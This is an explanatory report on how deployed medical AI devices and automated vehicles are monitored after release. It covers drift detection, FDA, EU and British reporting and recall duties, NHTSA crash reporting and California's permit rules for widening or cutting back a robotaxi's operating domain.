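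An earlier outcome can sometimes stand in for a later one. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) suggests that a hospital with a tool for predicting 30-day survival could also track how well it predicts 5-day survival. In radiology, Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026) proposes an "Ensemble Monitoring Model" that estimates how uncertain an AI's findings are, with brain bleeds as the test case. The model can warn doctors while the patient is still there. A low uncertainty estimate doesn't confirm a finding, since an AI can be wrong even when its confidence is high.

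Treatment can hide whether a prediction was right. If nurses help a patient whom a model expects to fall, they may never learn whether the patient would have fallen without help. Feng and colleagues give the example of a tool that warns of a dangerous drop in blood pressure. If staff get better at preventing the drops, the tool will appear to get worse, and someone may retrain or remove it even though it works.

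The cleanest solution is to withhold the warnings for a few randomly chosen patients and track their outcomes, but this is hard to justify if the warnings save lives. Looking only at patients whom staff left untreated is easier but misleading, because most of them had low predicted risks. Statisticians can try to correct for treatment, but this requires strong assumptions that must hold for as long as the monitoring continues. Feng and colleagues say there is no definitive solution yet.

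### Testing a safety case's assumptions

Vehicle makers have a similar problem with crashes, which are too rare and too serious to be the main warning of a shift. UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products, including vehicles, uses safety performance indicators to test the claims in a safety case. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold, tied to a particular claim. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim no longer holds, even if nobody has been hurt.

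Suppose a safety case assumes that a robotaxi fleet meets an unmapped road closure at most once every 10,000 km. The operator should then expect no more than about 10 closures over 100,000 km. If the fleet meets 25, that is very unlikely to be chance, since the assumed rate would produce 25 or more less than once in 10,000 times. The operator has to revise the safety case even if the cars handled all 25 closures safely, because any calculation that relied on the old rate is now wrong.

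Indicators can also cover people's behaviour. An operator that assumes protesters will rarely block its cars can count how often they do and how long staff take to move each car.

The method would have suited Grampian's mammography machines well. A safety case could have included the claim that every image came from a software version on which Kheiron had calibrated Mia. The indicator would have been the number of images from any other version, with a threshold of zero. It would have raised an alarm on the first day after an upgrade, without waiting for confirmed cancers. But somebody would first have had to recognise that the software version mattered and write it down, because an indicator can only be set up for an assumption that someone has identified.

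### From alarm to investigation

Every added monitor brings more false alarms. If a hospital tests 20 unrelated inputs each week, each with a 5% false alarm rate, it will get about one false alarm a week. Staff will soon learn to ignore the alarms. Rabanser and colleagues used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests, or 0.25% for each of the 20 inputs. This keeps the chance of any false alarm each week to 5% at most, but it also makes real shifts harder to detect. A hospital would do better to monitor a few inputs that the model relies on heavily.

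Alarms can also have more than one level. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026), which reports the views of an expert group convened by the UK medicines regulator, describes a lower threshold for a warning and a higher one for action, both set according to the possible harm. A slow, slight drift in a screening tool might call for closer monitoring and a planned recalibration, while a sudden, large drift in a tool that decides who gets urgent care might justify suspending it at once.

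The group recommends that investigators first check whether performance has fallen, then look for changes in the patients or the measurements, and finally for changes in how people label or define the disease. This order is sensible when patient outcomes are known quickly, but if they take years, investigators will have to start with the patients and measurements, and may need to restrict the tool before they know whether its performance has fallen.

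Rotalinti and colleagues say that emerging guidance gives the maker the main responsibility for monitoring. Feng and colleagues see a conflict of interest in letting a maker judge its own product, but note that a maker can compare many hospitals, while a hospital sees only its own patients. They expect makers and hospitals to share the work, and want hospitals to set up dedicated teams of doctors, statisticians and IT staff.

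Few hospitals seem close to this. Stanford HAI reports that most radiology AI in use lacks robust performance monitoring. A hospital without a statistician could still keep a dated log of every scanner update, new record field and change in clinical guidelines, and share it with the makers of its AI tools. The log would show an investigator what changed in the week of an alarm, which is the first thing they need to know.

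## How medical devices are watched after sale

Medical-device law makes the manufacturer responsible for most post-market surveillance, the collection and review of evidence about a product in use. But the manufacturer often depends on hospitals to learn that something is wrong. Whether a hospital has to tell anyone that one of its AI tools is getting worse depends on the country and on whether a patient was harmed.

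Suppose a hospital uses an AI tool to flag brain bleeds on CT scans, so that radiologists read those scans first. The hospital sees about 50 bleeds a quarter. The tool normally catches 90% of them and misses about 5, but last quarter it missed 12. Chance alone would produce 12 or more misses only about once in 300 quarters, so something has probably changed. The radiologists found all 12 bleeds when they reached those scans, but some patients waited hours longer than they should have.

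### Reporting in the United States

A US hospital must report a device problem only if a patient died or was seriously injured. Under the FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements*, a hospital that suspects a device contributed to a death has 10 working days to tell the FDA and the maker. It reports a serious injury only to the maker, or to the FDA if it doesn't know who the maker is. It may report malfunctions voluntarily. Doctors' offices are exempt from these requirements.

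The brain-bleed signal would therefore probably reach the maker as a phone call or an email. Either would count as a complaint, which the FDA defines as any communication alleging a deficiency in things such as a device's quality, reliability or performance. The maker must decide whether each complaint describes a reportable event.

The maker has 30 calendar days to tell the FDA about a death or serious injury that its device may have caused or contributed to, or about a malfunction that would be likely to cause or contribute to one if it happened again. The deadline is five working days if the maker has to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health.

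### Why gradual decline goes unreported

It is hard to say whether a missed bleed is a malfunction. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a device that predicts an 80% chance of disease for a patient who turns out to be healthy. This case alone can't show whether the device failed, because the prediction left a 20% chance that the patient was healthy. If the device gives the same 80% prediction to 100 patients and only 30 are ill, it is clearly miscalibrated. But this fault is visible only across many patients, and the US reporting system handles individual events.

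The brain-bleed tool has the same problem. Its maker expects it to miss one bleed in ten, so about 5 of the 12 misses would have happened anyway, and nobody can tell which ones. A maker that evaluates each miss separately could honestly conclude that each is the kind of error it had already disclosed.

Counting injuries wouldn't help much either. Suppose one missed bleed in 20 leads to a serious injury, because radiologists find the rest in time. With 5 misses a quarter, the hospital would report about one injury a year, and with 12 it would report two or three. Even if the average stayed at one a year, the hospital would see two or more in about one year in four, so the increase would look like bad luck.

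Babic and colleagues point out that staff who find a triage tool unhelpful may ignore it, and that people don't ordinarily think to report a tool for being unhelpful. Large numbers of false alerts, like those that led Michigan's committee to switch off its sepsis model, could go unreported for the same reason.

The US system also has no way to report distribution shift itself. If a maker learns that hospitals are using its tool on patients much older than those it was tested on, the maker has no adverse event to report until somebody is hurt or the tool malfunctions.

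### What the FDA's database contains

The FDA receives more than two million reports a year about all kinds of medical devices, according to its *Medical Device Reporting (MDR)*. It publishes them in a database called MAUDE. Babic and colleagues searched this database for reports on 823 AI devices and found 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. The FDA had cleared all these devices through its 510(k) route, in which a maker shows that a new product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

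Two products account for 594 of the 943 reports: a bioMérieux system that identifies microbes and a DarioHealth blood glucose monitor. The paper's text attributes more than 98% of the reports to fewer than five devices, but in its table the four largest product categories add up to only 82%. Either way, the reports are highly concentrated and reveal little about the most common AI devices. Radiology accounts for 78% of the 1,357 FDA-cleared devices counted in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*.

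A high number of reports doesn't prove that a product is bad. Its maker may be unusually careful about reporting, and the database doesn't record how often people use each device. Some classifications are also misleading. According to both reports classified as deaths, the device was not responsible. One report classified as an injury involved a missed heart problem, which the maker later attributed to an analyst's mistake. A patient-monitoring platform had only two reports, but both described emergency alerts that never reached the intended staff.

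The reports leave out much of what an investigator would need. None of the 943 gives the location of the event, and 32% have no date, compared with about 22% for devices in general. In Grampian, the team could trace the jump in Mia's recall rate to a software upgrade because it knew which machine had taken each image and when. A regulator couldn't trace such a change from reports that lack dates and locations.

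Babic and colleagues propose that makers report to the FDA every quarter if they have significantly updated their training data or if the conditions of use have changed substantially. These reports would give the FDA a record of how far each device's encountered domain had moved from its declared one, but they could include only the changes the maker knew about.

### Corrections and recalls

Suppose the maker of the brain-bleed tool finds that the hospital's new CT scanner caused the extra misses. It could adjust the model or change the label to exclude that scanner. FDA's *Recalls, Corrections and Removals (Devices)* treats both as corrections, a term that covers modifying, adjusting or relabelling a device without taking it away. If the maker makes either correction to reduce a risk to health, it must report it within 10 working days of starting it, even if users' mistakes caused the problem.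 A maker in the US that narrows a declared domain for safety reasons therefore usually has to tell the regulator.

A correction or removal counts as a recall if the FDA judges that the product violates the law. The FDA sorts recalls into three classes. Class I means a reasonable probability of death or serious harm, Class II means temporary harm or a remote chance of serious harm, and Class III means any harm is unlikely.

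Almost all recalls are voluntary. If a maker refuses to act and the FDA finds a reasonable probability of death or serious harm, it can order the maker to stop distributing the device and to tell hospitals to stop using it. The FDA can later extend the order to a full recall. Twelve late diagnoses at one hospital might not be enough evidence for that.

Makers don't have to report changes that improve a device's performance without reducing a risk to health or remedying a violation. This exemption is reasonable for a faster menu, but it is unclear when improving a model's accuracy counts as reducing a risk to health. A maker could fix a model whose accuracy had declined, describe the update as an improvement, and leave no public record of the decline.

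This gap affects every study of recalls. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) excluded software updates that nobody had labelled as recalls. It found 182 recall events, affecting 60 of 950 AI devices (6.3%). Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of these events. Seventy-nine of the 182 (43%) came within a year of clearance, about double the rate for all 510(k) devices.

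Such early recalls suggest that many of the faults were present at launch or appeared as soon as the devices reached ordinary hospitals, since slow drift would take longer to cause a recall. Lee and colleagues also found that the odds of recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation. They suggest that the FDA could grant clearances that lapse unless the maker supplies confirming data, which would put a time limit on the declared domain.

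In *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*, Chen, Teng and colleagues (2025) sorted 162 recalls among 878 AI devices by root cause. The causes come mainly from the makers' own analyses. Software design accounted for 68 recalls (42%), and makers were still investigating another 37. The FDA's list of causes includes "software in the use environment", which seems to fit a problem such as Mia's. It accounts for 93 recalls of 510(k) devices in general but none of the AI recalls. Either changes in a hospital's equipment rarely lead to the recall of an AI device, or makers put such cases under software design, and the database doesn't show which.

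Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, searched MAUDE and safety notices from 18 European countries for problems with 903 devices. Of these devices, 43 (4.8%) had been recalled in the US, after a median of 458 days. Usage problems, such as failing to use the software as the maker expected, were the most common kind among the recalled devices and were reported for 12 of them.

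Devices with usage problems had about 3.3 times the rate of recall in the team's model, but the 95% credible interval runs from 0.97 to 10.71, so the true effect could be small or absent. This estimate is the closest these studies come to measuring what happens when people use a device outside its declared domain.

Ren also found that 22 of the 43 recalled devices had no problem reports in MAUDE and no European safety notices, so anyone who relied on those two sources would have had no warning about those 22 devices.

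*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that 5.2% of the AI devices cleared up to July 2023 had adverse events reported after sale and 5.8% had been recalled. Both rates are lower than those for other 510(k) devices. AI devices may be safer, but their failures are also easier to overlook. A patient with a broken implant is likely to notice, while a patient whose tumour an AI missed has no reason to complain until someone else finds the tumour.

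### Ordered studies and quality systems

The FDA doesn't have to wait for reports. Under section 522 of the main US law on medical devices, it can order a maker to study a product already in use. FDA's *522 Postmarket Surveillance Studies Program* lists four grounds for an order, and one is enough:

- failure of the device would be reasonably likely to have serious health consequences;
- the FDA expects significant use in children;
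- the device is meant to stay in the body for more than a year;
- the device sustains or supports life outside a hospital or similar facility.

The brain-bleed tool could qualify on the first ground if it belongs to one of the two higher risk classes. A study could compare the tool's sensitivity across hospitals and scanners, a comparison that separate incident reports don't allow. The FDA can order such a study when it clears the tool or at any time after.

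But the procedure is slow. FDAnews' *FDA Issues Guidance on Postmarket Device Studies* reports that a maker should submit a plan within 30 days of the order and begin surveillance within 15 months. At seven extra misses a quarter, the hospital could have 35 more missed bleeds before surveillance began. The FDA would also need a reason to suspect the tool, and an increase in misses that nobody has to report is unlikely to provide one.

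US rules also cover device makers' quality systems. A regulation that took effect on 2 February 2026 incorporates ISO 13485, the international standard for these systems. According to FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation*, inspectors can now read management reviews, internal audits and audits of suppliers, which the old rules exempted from inspection.

For the brain-bleed tool, an inspector could check whether managers had discussed the hospital's complaint and what they did about it. This check is possible only when a hospital has complained. The FDA also describes the new requirements as substantially similar to the old ones, so makers don't have a new duty to watch for drift.

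### The same signal in the European Union

Under EU law, makers must do more before anyone complains. *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), usually called the Medical Device Regulation, requires them to gather data on a device "actively and systematically" throughout its lifetime, in proportion to its risk. They must write a surveillance plan (Article 84) and keep it with the device's technical documentation.

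Article 83 requires makers to use the data to update the risk assessment, the instructions and the label, among other things. If the maker of the brain-bleed tool learns that it performs badly with a new scanner, it has to update the instructions, even though a regulator accepted the old ones. This rule comes closest, of all those here, to a standing duty to keep the declared domain up to date.

Makers of all but the lowest-risk devices must also write a periodic safety update report (Article 86). They must update it at least once a year for the two highest risk classes and at least every two years for the class below. The report includes sales, an estimate of the size and characteristics of the population using the device and, where practicable, how often people use it. Babic and colleagues found this information missing in the US. The report could reveal a change in the patients before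 anyone is hurt, although a yearly update may come too late if the device's performance declines quickly.

Article 87 sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents to national authorities, and these are shorter than the American ones. An incident is serious if it led, or might have led, to death or a serious deterioration in someone's health, so a missed bleed can qualify even if the patient recovers.

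| Event | US hospital's duty | US maker's deadline | EU maker's deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| More misses, no serious harm | None | 30 days, if a repeat would be likely to cause death or serious injury | 15 days, if a miss might have led to death or serious harm; otherwise, a significant rise may require a trend report |
| Serious injury | Tell the maker within 10 working days | 30 days | 15 days, or 10 if the harm was unanticipated |
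| Death | Tell the maker and the FDA within 10 working days | 30 days | 10 days |
| Urgent danger to public health | No separate duty | 5 working days | 2 days |

A maker that isn't sure whether an incident is reportable must still report it by the deadline. The Regulation requires governments to encourage health professionals, users and patients to report incidents, but it doesn't require hospitals to do so. National authorities must pass on what they learn to the maker.

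After reporting a serious incident, the maker must investigate it. It must tell the authorities before altering the device in a way that might affect later analysis of the cause. For an AI tool, this probably means keeping a copy of the model and its settings before installing an update. If the maker corrects the problem, it must send users a notice that explains the risk without understating it and tells them what to do.

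Article 88, the rule on trends, is the best fit for gradual decline. A maker must report a statistically significant rise in the frequency or severity of incidents that aren't serious, if the rise could significantly affect the balance of benefits and risks and could expose people to unacceptable risks. The maker compares current figures with the frequency it predicted in its own documents. It also chooses the statistical method and the observation period, and these choices can determine whether it finds a significant rise.

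Suppose the misses don't count as serious incidents, and the maker supplies 20 hospitals like the one with the extra misses. Together they see 1,000 bleeds a quarter. The maker expects 100 misses and gets 107, because one hospital has 12 instead of 5. The standard deviation is normally about 9.5, so the rise looks like chance. If the maker tests each hospital separately, the 12 misses stand out. It would then get a false alarm at one of the hospitals about once every four years, which seems acceptable.

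Both methods depend on the maker hearing about the misses. If radiologists find each missed bleed themselves and don't report it, the maker could have no incidents to count. Article 83 already requires the maker to actively look for performance data, so only waiting for complaints is not enough.

These rules may change. The European Parliament's page *Simplifying and reducing the burden of the rules on medical devices* describes a proposal to reduce the burden on device makers. The proposal was still going through the legislative process in May 2026. Separate duties under the EU AI Act will apply to most AI medical devices from 2 August 2028, according to Arthur Cox's *Medtech Regulatory and Compliance*.

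### Great Britain's rules since June 2025

On 16 June 2025, Great Britain introduced stricter rules for monitoring medical devices after sale. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) enforces them, and its *Medical devices* says they should make incidents and trends easier to trace. McCarty's *MHRA advises industry that new requirements are now in place* (2025) says manufacturers have at most 15 days to report a serious incident.

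Makers must also report trends, even if no single event is serious enough to report, as CMS's *New post-market medical device surveillance regulations take effect in Great Britain* explains. According to the consultancy Casus Consulting, this duty applies if the maker considers that the increase in events could have a significant adverse effect on its risk analysis. As in the EU, the maker therefore makes the first judgement about whether to report a trend, even though it has the most to lose from the report.

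Under the British guidance, if an incident arises from the combined use of devices from different makers, the MHRA expects each maker to report it. If a mammography upgrade and a breast-screening AI together caused a serious incident, both companies would have to investigate it, including the one that knew what the upgrade had changed. But an increase in false alarms, like Mia's in Grampian, mostly leads to unnecessary tests, and it isn't clear that these would count as serious.

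Products that makers discontinued before the rules took effect remain under the older requirements, which the MHRA describes as generally less strict. If a hospital keeps using one of these AI tools for years, the tool could therefore be monitored less closely than newer ones, even though it is more likely to be out of date.

### The FDA's plans for AI devices

In January 2025 the FDA published a 67-page draft guidance specifically for AI devices. Al-Faruque (2025), in *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices*, reports that it covers the whole life of a product. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025), it addresses what goes into a marketing application and how the device is designed, developed, deployed and maintained. Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care* says that the FDA expects makers to monitor performance after sale well enough to identify drift.

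A maker that followed this advice would plan its monitoring before any hospital complained. If it then found that the model needed retraining, it might still have to submit a new application to the FDA, unless the agency had already authorised a predetermined change control plan.

The FDA has been slow to finish the guidance. The consultant Ran Chen (2026), in *FDA AI-Enabled Device Software Guidance*, still described it as a draft in May 2026. An FDA agenda puts the final version on its "B-list" of documents to publish if resources allow. Even final guidance is only a recommendation, so a maker could choose another approach.

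In September 2025 the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in everyday use. According to RAPS's *FDA seeks input on evaluating AI-enabled medical devices* (2025), from a professional society for regulatory staff, the request covered six areas:

- performance metrics;
- methods of evaluation in everyday use;
- sources of data and quality management;
- triggers for further checks, and how to respond to them;
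- how people and AI interact;
- users' experience.

The FDA acknowledged that makers mostly evaluate their devices on past data or fixed benchmarks, which don't predict performance well when conditions change. Comments were due by 1 December 2025. The new quality-system regulation took effect two months later, but the FDA had finalised it in January 2024, so it wasn't a response to the comments.

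### The industry's reply

The FDA received more than 100 comments, according to the trade news site MedTech Dive. The device industry mostly argued against new requirements. AdvaMed, a trade association, said that existing quality systems provide strong ways to monitor devices and that duplicate rules could harm safety and innovation.

Another association, the Medical Device Manufacturers Association (MDMA), listed the relevant parts of ISO 13485, which cover feedback, complaints, products that fail to meet requirements, and improvement (quoted in RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*). Olympus, which makes endoscopes, said that manufacturers already collect device logs and complaints.

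MDMA also argued that locked models may carry less risk and need no post-market monitoring. It is right that continual learning brings extra risks, but the best evidence of decline is for locked models, and it is strongly against exempting them. Neither Mia in Grampian nor the four systems that Kopanitsa followed had changed when their results got worse.

The argument about quality systems is stronger. ISO 13485's clauses on feedback and improvement are broad enough to cover drift, and a conscientious maker could use them to track its tool's performance at every hospital. But another maker could try to satisfy them with an inbox for complaints. Complaints seem to produce very little information about AI devices, since most of the 943 reports in 14 years came from two products. RAPS also reports that complaint handling and feedback are among the most common problems FDA inspectors have noted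 under the new regulation.

Hospitals don't want to be responsible for monitoring either. The American Hospital Association asked the FDA to make manufacturers monitor their devices, with anything from periodic revalidation to continuous surveillance depending on the risk. It warned that some hospitals, particularly rural ones, may lack the staff for this work. The American College of Surgeons also said that vendors should be responsible for monitoring.

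Makers want to rely on feedback from hospitals, but hospitals say they can't always provide it. The maker of the brain-bleed tool can't count misses without the radiologists' diagnoses, and a small hospital may not notice that 12 is an unusual number. Patients also bear burdens that neither is likely to record. Andrea Downing of the Light Collective, a patients' rights group, told the FDA that errors by AI devices can lead to extra visits, extra tests and distress, which rarely appear in the usual statistics.

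AdvaMed is right that one method of monitoring won't suit every device. Sensitivity is useless as an early warning for a clinic that needs seven years to collect enough confirmed cases, but it works well for a tool whose results radiologists check the same day. The FDA could allow for this within the existing quality-system rules by asking each maker to state what it will measure, what it will compare the results with, and what result will make it act. Inspectors could then check whether it had done so.

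The plan for the brain-bleed tool could be short. Every quarter, each hospital would tell the maker how many bleeds its radiologists found and how many of those the tool missed. The maker would investigate any hospital where the tool missed 12 or more bleeds out of 50.

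## How automated vehicles are watched and who may redraw their limits

A robotaxi operator can learn of a problem much sooner than the maker of a hospital's AI tool. The operator's cars record their surroundings, while the toolmaker may have to wait for a radiologist to report the problem. In the United States, though, federal rules mostly require the operator to report crashes and defects. Whether a driverless car needs a permit depends on the state.

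Suppose a company runs robotaxis in a California city by day, at up to 35 mph and never in heavy rain. It wants to add night driving, and the city is building a tram line through the area where the cars operate. The company will need permission to drive at night, but nobody has to approve its ODD again when the trams start running.

### Crash reports to the federal regulator

NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, collects crash reports under an order first issued in 2021. The current version, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025 and lasts until April 2028. It applies to named manufacturers and operators, and covers both automated driving systems (Levels 3 to 5) and Level 2 driver assistance, in which the car steers and brakes but a person must watch the road.

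A company must report a crash if its driving system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before it. Without that window, a company could leave out crashes in which the system handed control back to the driver just before impact. The deadline for reporting depends on the harm and the type of system.

| Result of the crash | Automated driving system | Level 2 driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Death, a trip to hospital, a pedestrian or cyclist struck, or an airbag deployed | 5 days | 5 days |
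| A vehicle towed away, with none of the above | 5 days | No report |
| Only property damage, probably above $1,000 | 15th of the next month | No report |
| Less damage, but the car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | 15th of the next month | No report |

The deadlines run from the day the company hears of the crash, even if the source is a news report it hasn't checked. A company that reports late or untruthfully can be fined up to $27,874 a day for each violation, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

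Earlier versions were stricter, giving companies one day to report the most serious crashes and requiring a monthly report even when they had nothing to report. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explains that the one-day deadline forced companies to keep staff available at weekends, while the agency often didn't follow up for several days. NHTSA now estimates the yearly paperwork at 19,208 hours, down from 31,319, partly because it changed the requirements and partly because it improved its estimates.

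The longer deadline probably does little harm, since most companies contact NHTSA directly after a notable crash. Ending the monthly "nothing to report" filing does more harm, because NHTSA can no longer tell from its files whether a company that filed nothing had no crashes or forgot to report them. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* objects most to the tow-away exemption for Level 2 cars, which are the ones people can buy.

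The order has a more basic problem for anyone checking whether a car's ODD still fits the road. A car that drives into an unfamiliar kind of junction and gets through without touching anything produces no report. The form includes a question about whether the car was inside its ODD at the time of a crash, but a company may ask NHTSA to keep the answer confidential, along with the software version and the written account of what happened. NHTSA still sees all three, but outside researchers may not, and they would need at least the first two to check whether crashes cluster outside the declared domain or after an update.

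The order also doesn't require companies to report their fleets' total mileage, so a rise in crashes can make a company's cars look less safe even when their crash rate has fallen. For example, if a company's cars have 12 crashes in one million miles one quarter and 18 crashes in two million miles the next, the rate falls from 12 crashes per million miles to 9.

### Investigations and recalls

NHTSA uses the reports to look for defects, and it can also open an investigation in response to complaints, news reports or incidents without a crash. It usually starts with a preliminary evaluation and moves to a fuller engineering analysis if the problem looks serious. The agency can demand documents and data from the company at any stage.

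The maker is responsible for recalling its vehicles. Once it decides that they have a safety defect, it must report the defect to NHTSA within five working days and then fix it free of charge. If the maker disputes the defect, NHTSA can order a recall after giving it a chance to respond, and the maker can challenge the order in court. Most recalls happen without an order because the maker agrees to file.

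A recall of an automated car can be a software update or a restriction on where the car drives, so it can accompany or impose a narrower operational design domain (ODD). Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that Waymo recalled thousands of cars and suspended freeway driving after its cars drove through roadworks at speed.

The legal test for a defect is whether it creates an unreasonable risk to safety, regardless of what the maker wrote in its ODD. If a dangerous car drives itself into conditions the ODD excludes, the company can't defend it simply by pointing to the exclusion. This makes recall law a useful backstop, but it works only after the cars have started to behave dangerously.

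### No federal approval comes first

No federal agency approves an ODD before a company uses it. US makers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, and *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, from the law firm Sidley, notes that there is still no federal regulation of automated driving systems. Under federal law, the company in the example could start driving at night without waiting for approval.

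Two bills in Congress could change this. The SELF DRIVE Act would be the first law Congress has passed specifically on the safety of self-driving vehicles, according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Bill Sponsor's *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026) says the Act would require a safety case and set up a national store of crash data.

The bill would also limit what states can regulate, and support for it broke down over this. Smart Cities Dive (2026) reports that the bill advanced in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce in February by 12 votes to 11. Debbie Dingell, one of its two sponsors, withdrew her name and voted against it, though she still expected an eventual agreement. If Congress took this power from the states, California might lose its say over each company's ODD, and a federal safety case would have to be very good to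 make up for that.

The other bill, the $580 billion BUILD America 250 Act on transport, would create a federal framework for automated commercial vehicles, such as trucks, that cross state lines. The House transport committee passed it by 62 votes to 2 on 22 May 2026, and it then awaited a vote of the whole House (Office of Congressman Vince Fong, *Fong Autonomous Trucking Framework Provisions Pass Committee*, 2026). In June, Holland & Knight (2026), another law firm, wrote that it was unclear whether the House would agree on the wider bill or whether the Senate would take up the subject.

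NHTSA is also planning its own rules. Its head, Jonathan Morrison, told Bloomberg in July that the agency would ask for comments on "behavioral competencies" for automated vehicles, with tests to measure them, and aimed to finish before the end of President Trump's term. Claims Journal quotes him as wanting a manufacturer to "know with certainty whether or not the vehicle meets the requirements". At the same time, NHTSA is removing rules written for human drivers. In June it proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for cars that no person will ever drive.

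A pass-or-fail test would be an improvement on having no federal standard. But it would cover only the conditions its drafters anticipated, and a federal rule takes years to amend. A car could keep passing while the roads around it changed, just as a locked model keeps its accuracy figure after the patients have changed.

### Widening an ODD in California

California requires a permit to deploy automated vehicles, and in April 2026 its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) announced much more detailed rules. The maker still defines the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which its cars are designed to drive themselves. The DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires the maker to certify that its cars are designed to be incapable of driving themselves outside the ODD. The maker must also list common conditions that the cars can't handle reliably, such as bad weather, and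 explain how a car recognises weather that should make it stop.

The application includes a safety case, which covers hardware and software faults, the safety of the AI, cybersecurity and day-to-day operation. The DMV may ask outside experts to review it. The company must also tell local authorities in writing about the ODD, which roads its cars will use and when they will operate. The rules give these authorities no veto.

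After that, the company must apply again, for a fee of $3,275, before it does any of the following:

- changes the SAE level of automation;
- adds a type of road;
- raises the top speed by more than 15 mph above the permit;
- adds a geographic area;
- removes a restriction, such as the one on heavy rain;
- adds another make or model of vehicle;
- changes the days or hours of operation.

A company can't put the change into service until the DMV approves it. The company in the example would therefore have to apply before running its vehicles at night. It would need an updated safety case, backed by data from road tests or simulation, and a minimum number of test miles.

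| Vehicle | Test miles for a first permit | Test miles for widening |
|---|---|---|
| Most light vehicles | 50,000 in each test phase | 25,000 |
| Low-speed vehicles | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Heavy trucks | 500,000 in each test phase | 250,000 |

Testing has two phases, one with a safety driver and one without, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). A truck company must drive 250,000 miles to widen its operating domain. It may drive up to 200,000 of them in other states if it gives California the same reports as it does for miles driven there.

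For a light vehicle, 25,000 miles is not much. Five test cars that each drive 100 miles a day would finish in 50 days. Suppose some awkward situation turns up at random once every 10,000 miles at night, such as a road crew working without lights. The cars should meet it 2.5 times on average, and the chance that they never meet it is

e<sup>−2.5</sup> ≈ 8%

If a situation turns up once every 100,000 miles, the chance that the cars never meet it in a 25,000-mile test is e<sup>−0.25</sup>, or about 78%. A test of this length can show that the cars cope with ordinary nights, but not that they crash less often than people do, because American drivers have only about one police-reported crash every half a million miles.

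The wording also leaves a loophole, because the company must drive the miles "throughout the intended operational design domain", which includes the old part as well as the new. If the new part makes up a tenth of the total and the company spreads its tests evenly, only 2,500 miles fall in the new, untested part. The DMV can ask for more information and should do so in such a case.

A company with a permit for 35 mph can go up to 50 mph without a new application, although this roughly doubles the car's braking distance. It can't keep adding 15 mph this way, because each increase is measured from the speed in the approved permit. New software and different sensors on the same model of car are also missing from the list of changes that require an application, although either can narrow the conditions in which the car is safe.

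The DMV has 30 business days to say whether anything is missing from an application, and another 30 to point out weaknesses in the content. For cars without a driver, it must also give public notice 30 days before it approves the application. A permit has no expiry date and stays valid unless the DMV suspends or revokes it or the company gives it up.

### How California can cut an ODD back

The DMV can also shrink an ODD without shutting the company down. It can limit the area, types of road, weather, hours or number of cars, or require a person on board. This is sensible because a regulator that could only order a full suspension might wait too long to act if robotaxis drove well by day but badly at night.

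The DMV normally gives 30 days' written notice before restricting a permit. A company that asks for a hearing within ten days gets one before the restriction takes effect, and if the DMV doesn't decide in time, the restriction is postponed until it does. If there is an imminent hazard, the DMV can restrict the permit at once. The company then has five days to ask for a hearing and the DMV has up to 21 days to hold it, but the restriction stays in force in the meantime. To get the restriction lifted, the company must show how it has fixed the problem.

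The DMV may also act immediately against cars whose driving system is under an open NHTSA recall. A company that files a recall can therefore lose the use of those cars in California until it fixes them. This gives companies a strong reason to install the fix quickly, but also a reason to resist calling a problem a defect.

Emergency officials can close an area even faster. Since 1 July 2026, companies with light driverless cars have had to certify that they can respond to an electronic message that marks an area as closed. The company has two minutes to tell its fleet to leave or avoid the area, though a car stuck behind a fire engine may take longer to leave. The closure lasts as long as the official specifies.

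This kind of closure suits emergencies, because a suitable street may be full of fire hoses ten minutes later. The federal approach is much softer. In July, Morrison called on companies to stop their cars from obstructing emergency crews and planned to meet with them about it.

The DMV gets more data than NHTSA does for deciding when to use these powers. Companies must send it a copy of every federal report of a crash in California, and must keep doing so even if NHTSA cancels its reporting order. Every quarter, they also report the miles their cars drove and each time a Level 4 or 5 car got stuck, or state that none did. Those reports would probably have included the cars that protesters disabled with traffic cones in 2023. For Level 3 cars, companies report system failures that made a person take over.

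Police officers can now give a company a notice when one of its cars appears to break a traffic law. The company must forward it to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer saw a danger to others. The DMV can also ask a company about any trip outside its ODD, including trips the DMV learns about on social media. But companies don't have to report such trips routinely, even though these trips would be the most direct evidence that an ODD no longer fits.

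### When the road or the law changes

The tram line in the example isn't on California's list of changes that need approval, because the company hasn't changed anything. The rules cover it through two promises the company makes when it applies.

The company promises to update the driving system by the date any change in state or local traffic law takes effect, and to have a process for continually updating its maps as roads change. In privately owned cars, it must keep the driving system switched off until the owner has installed the latest of these updates.

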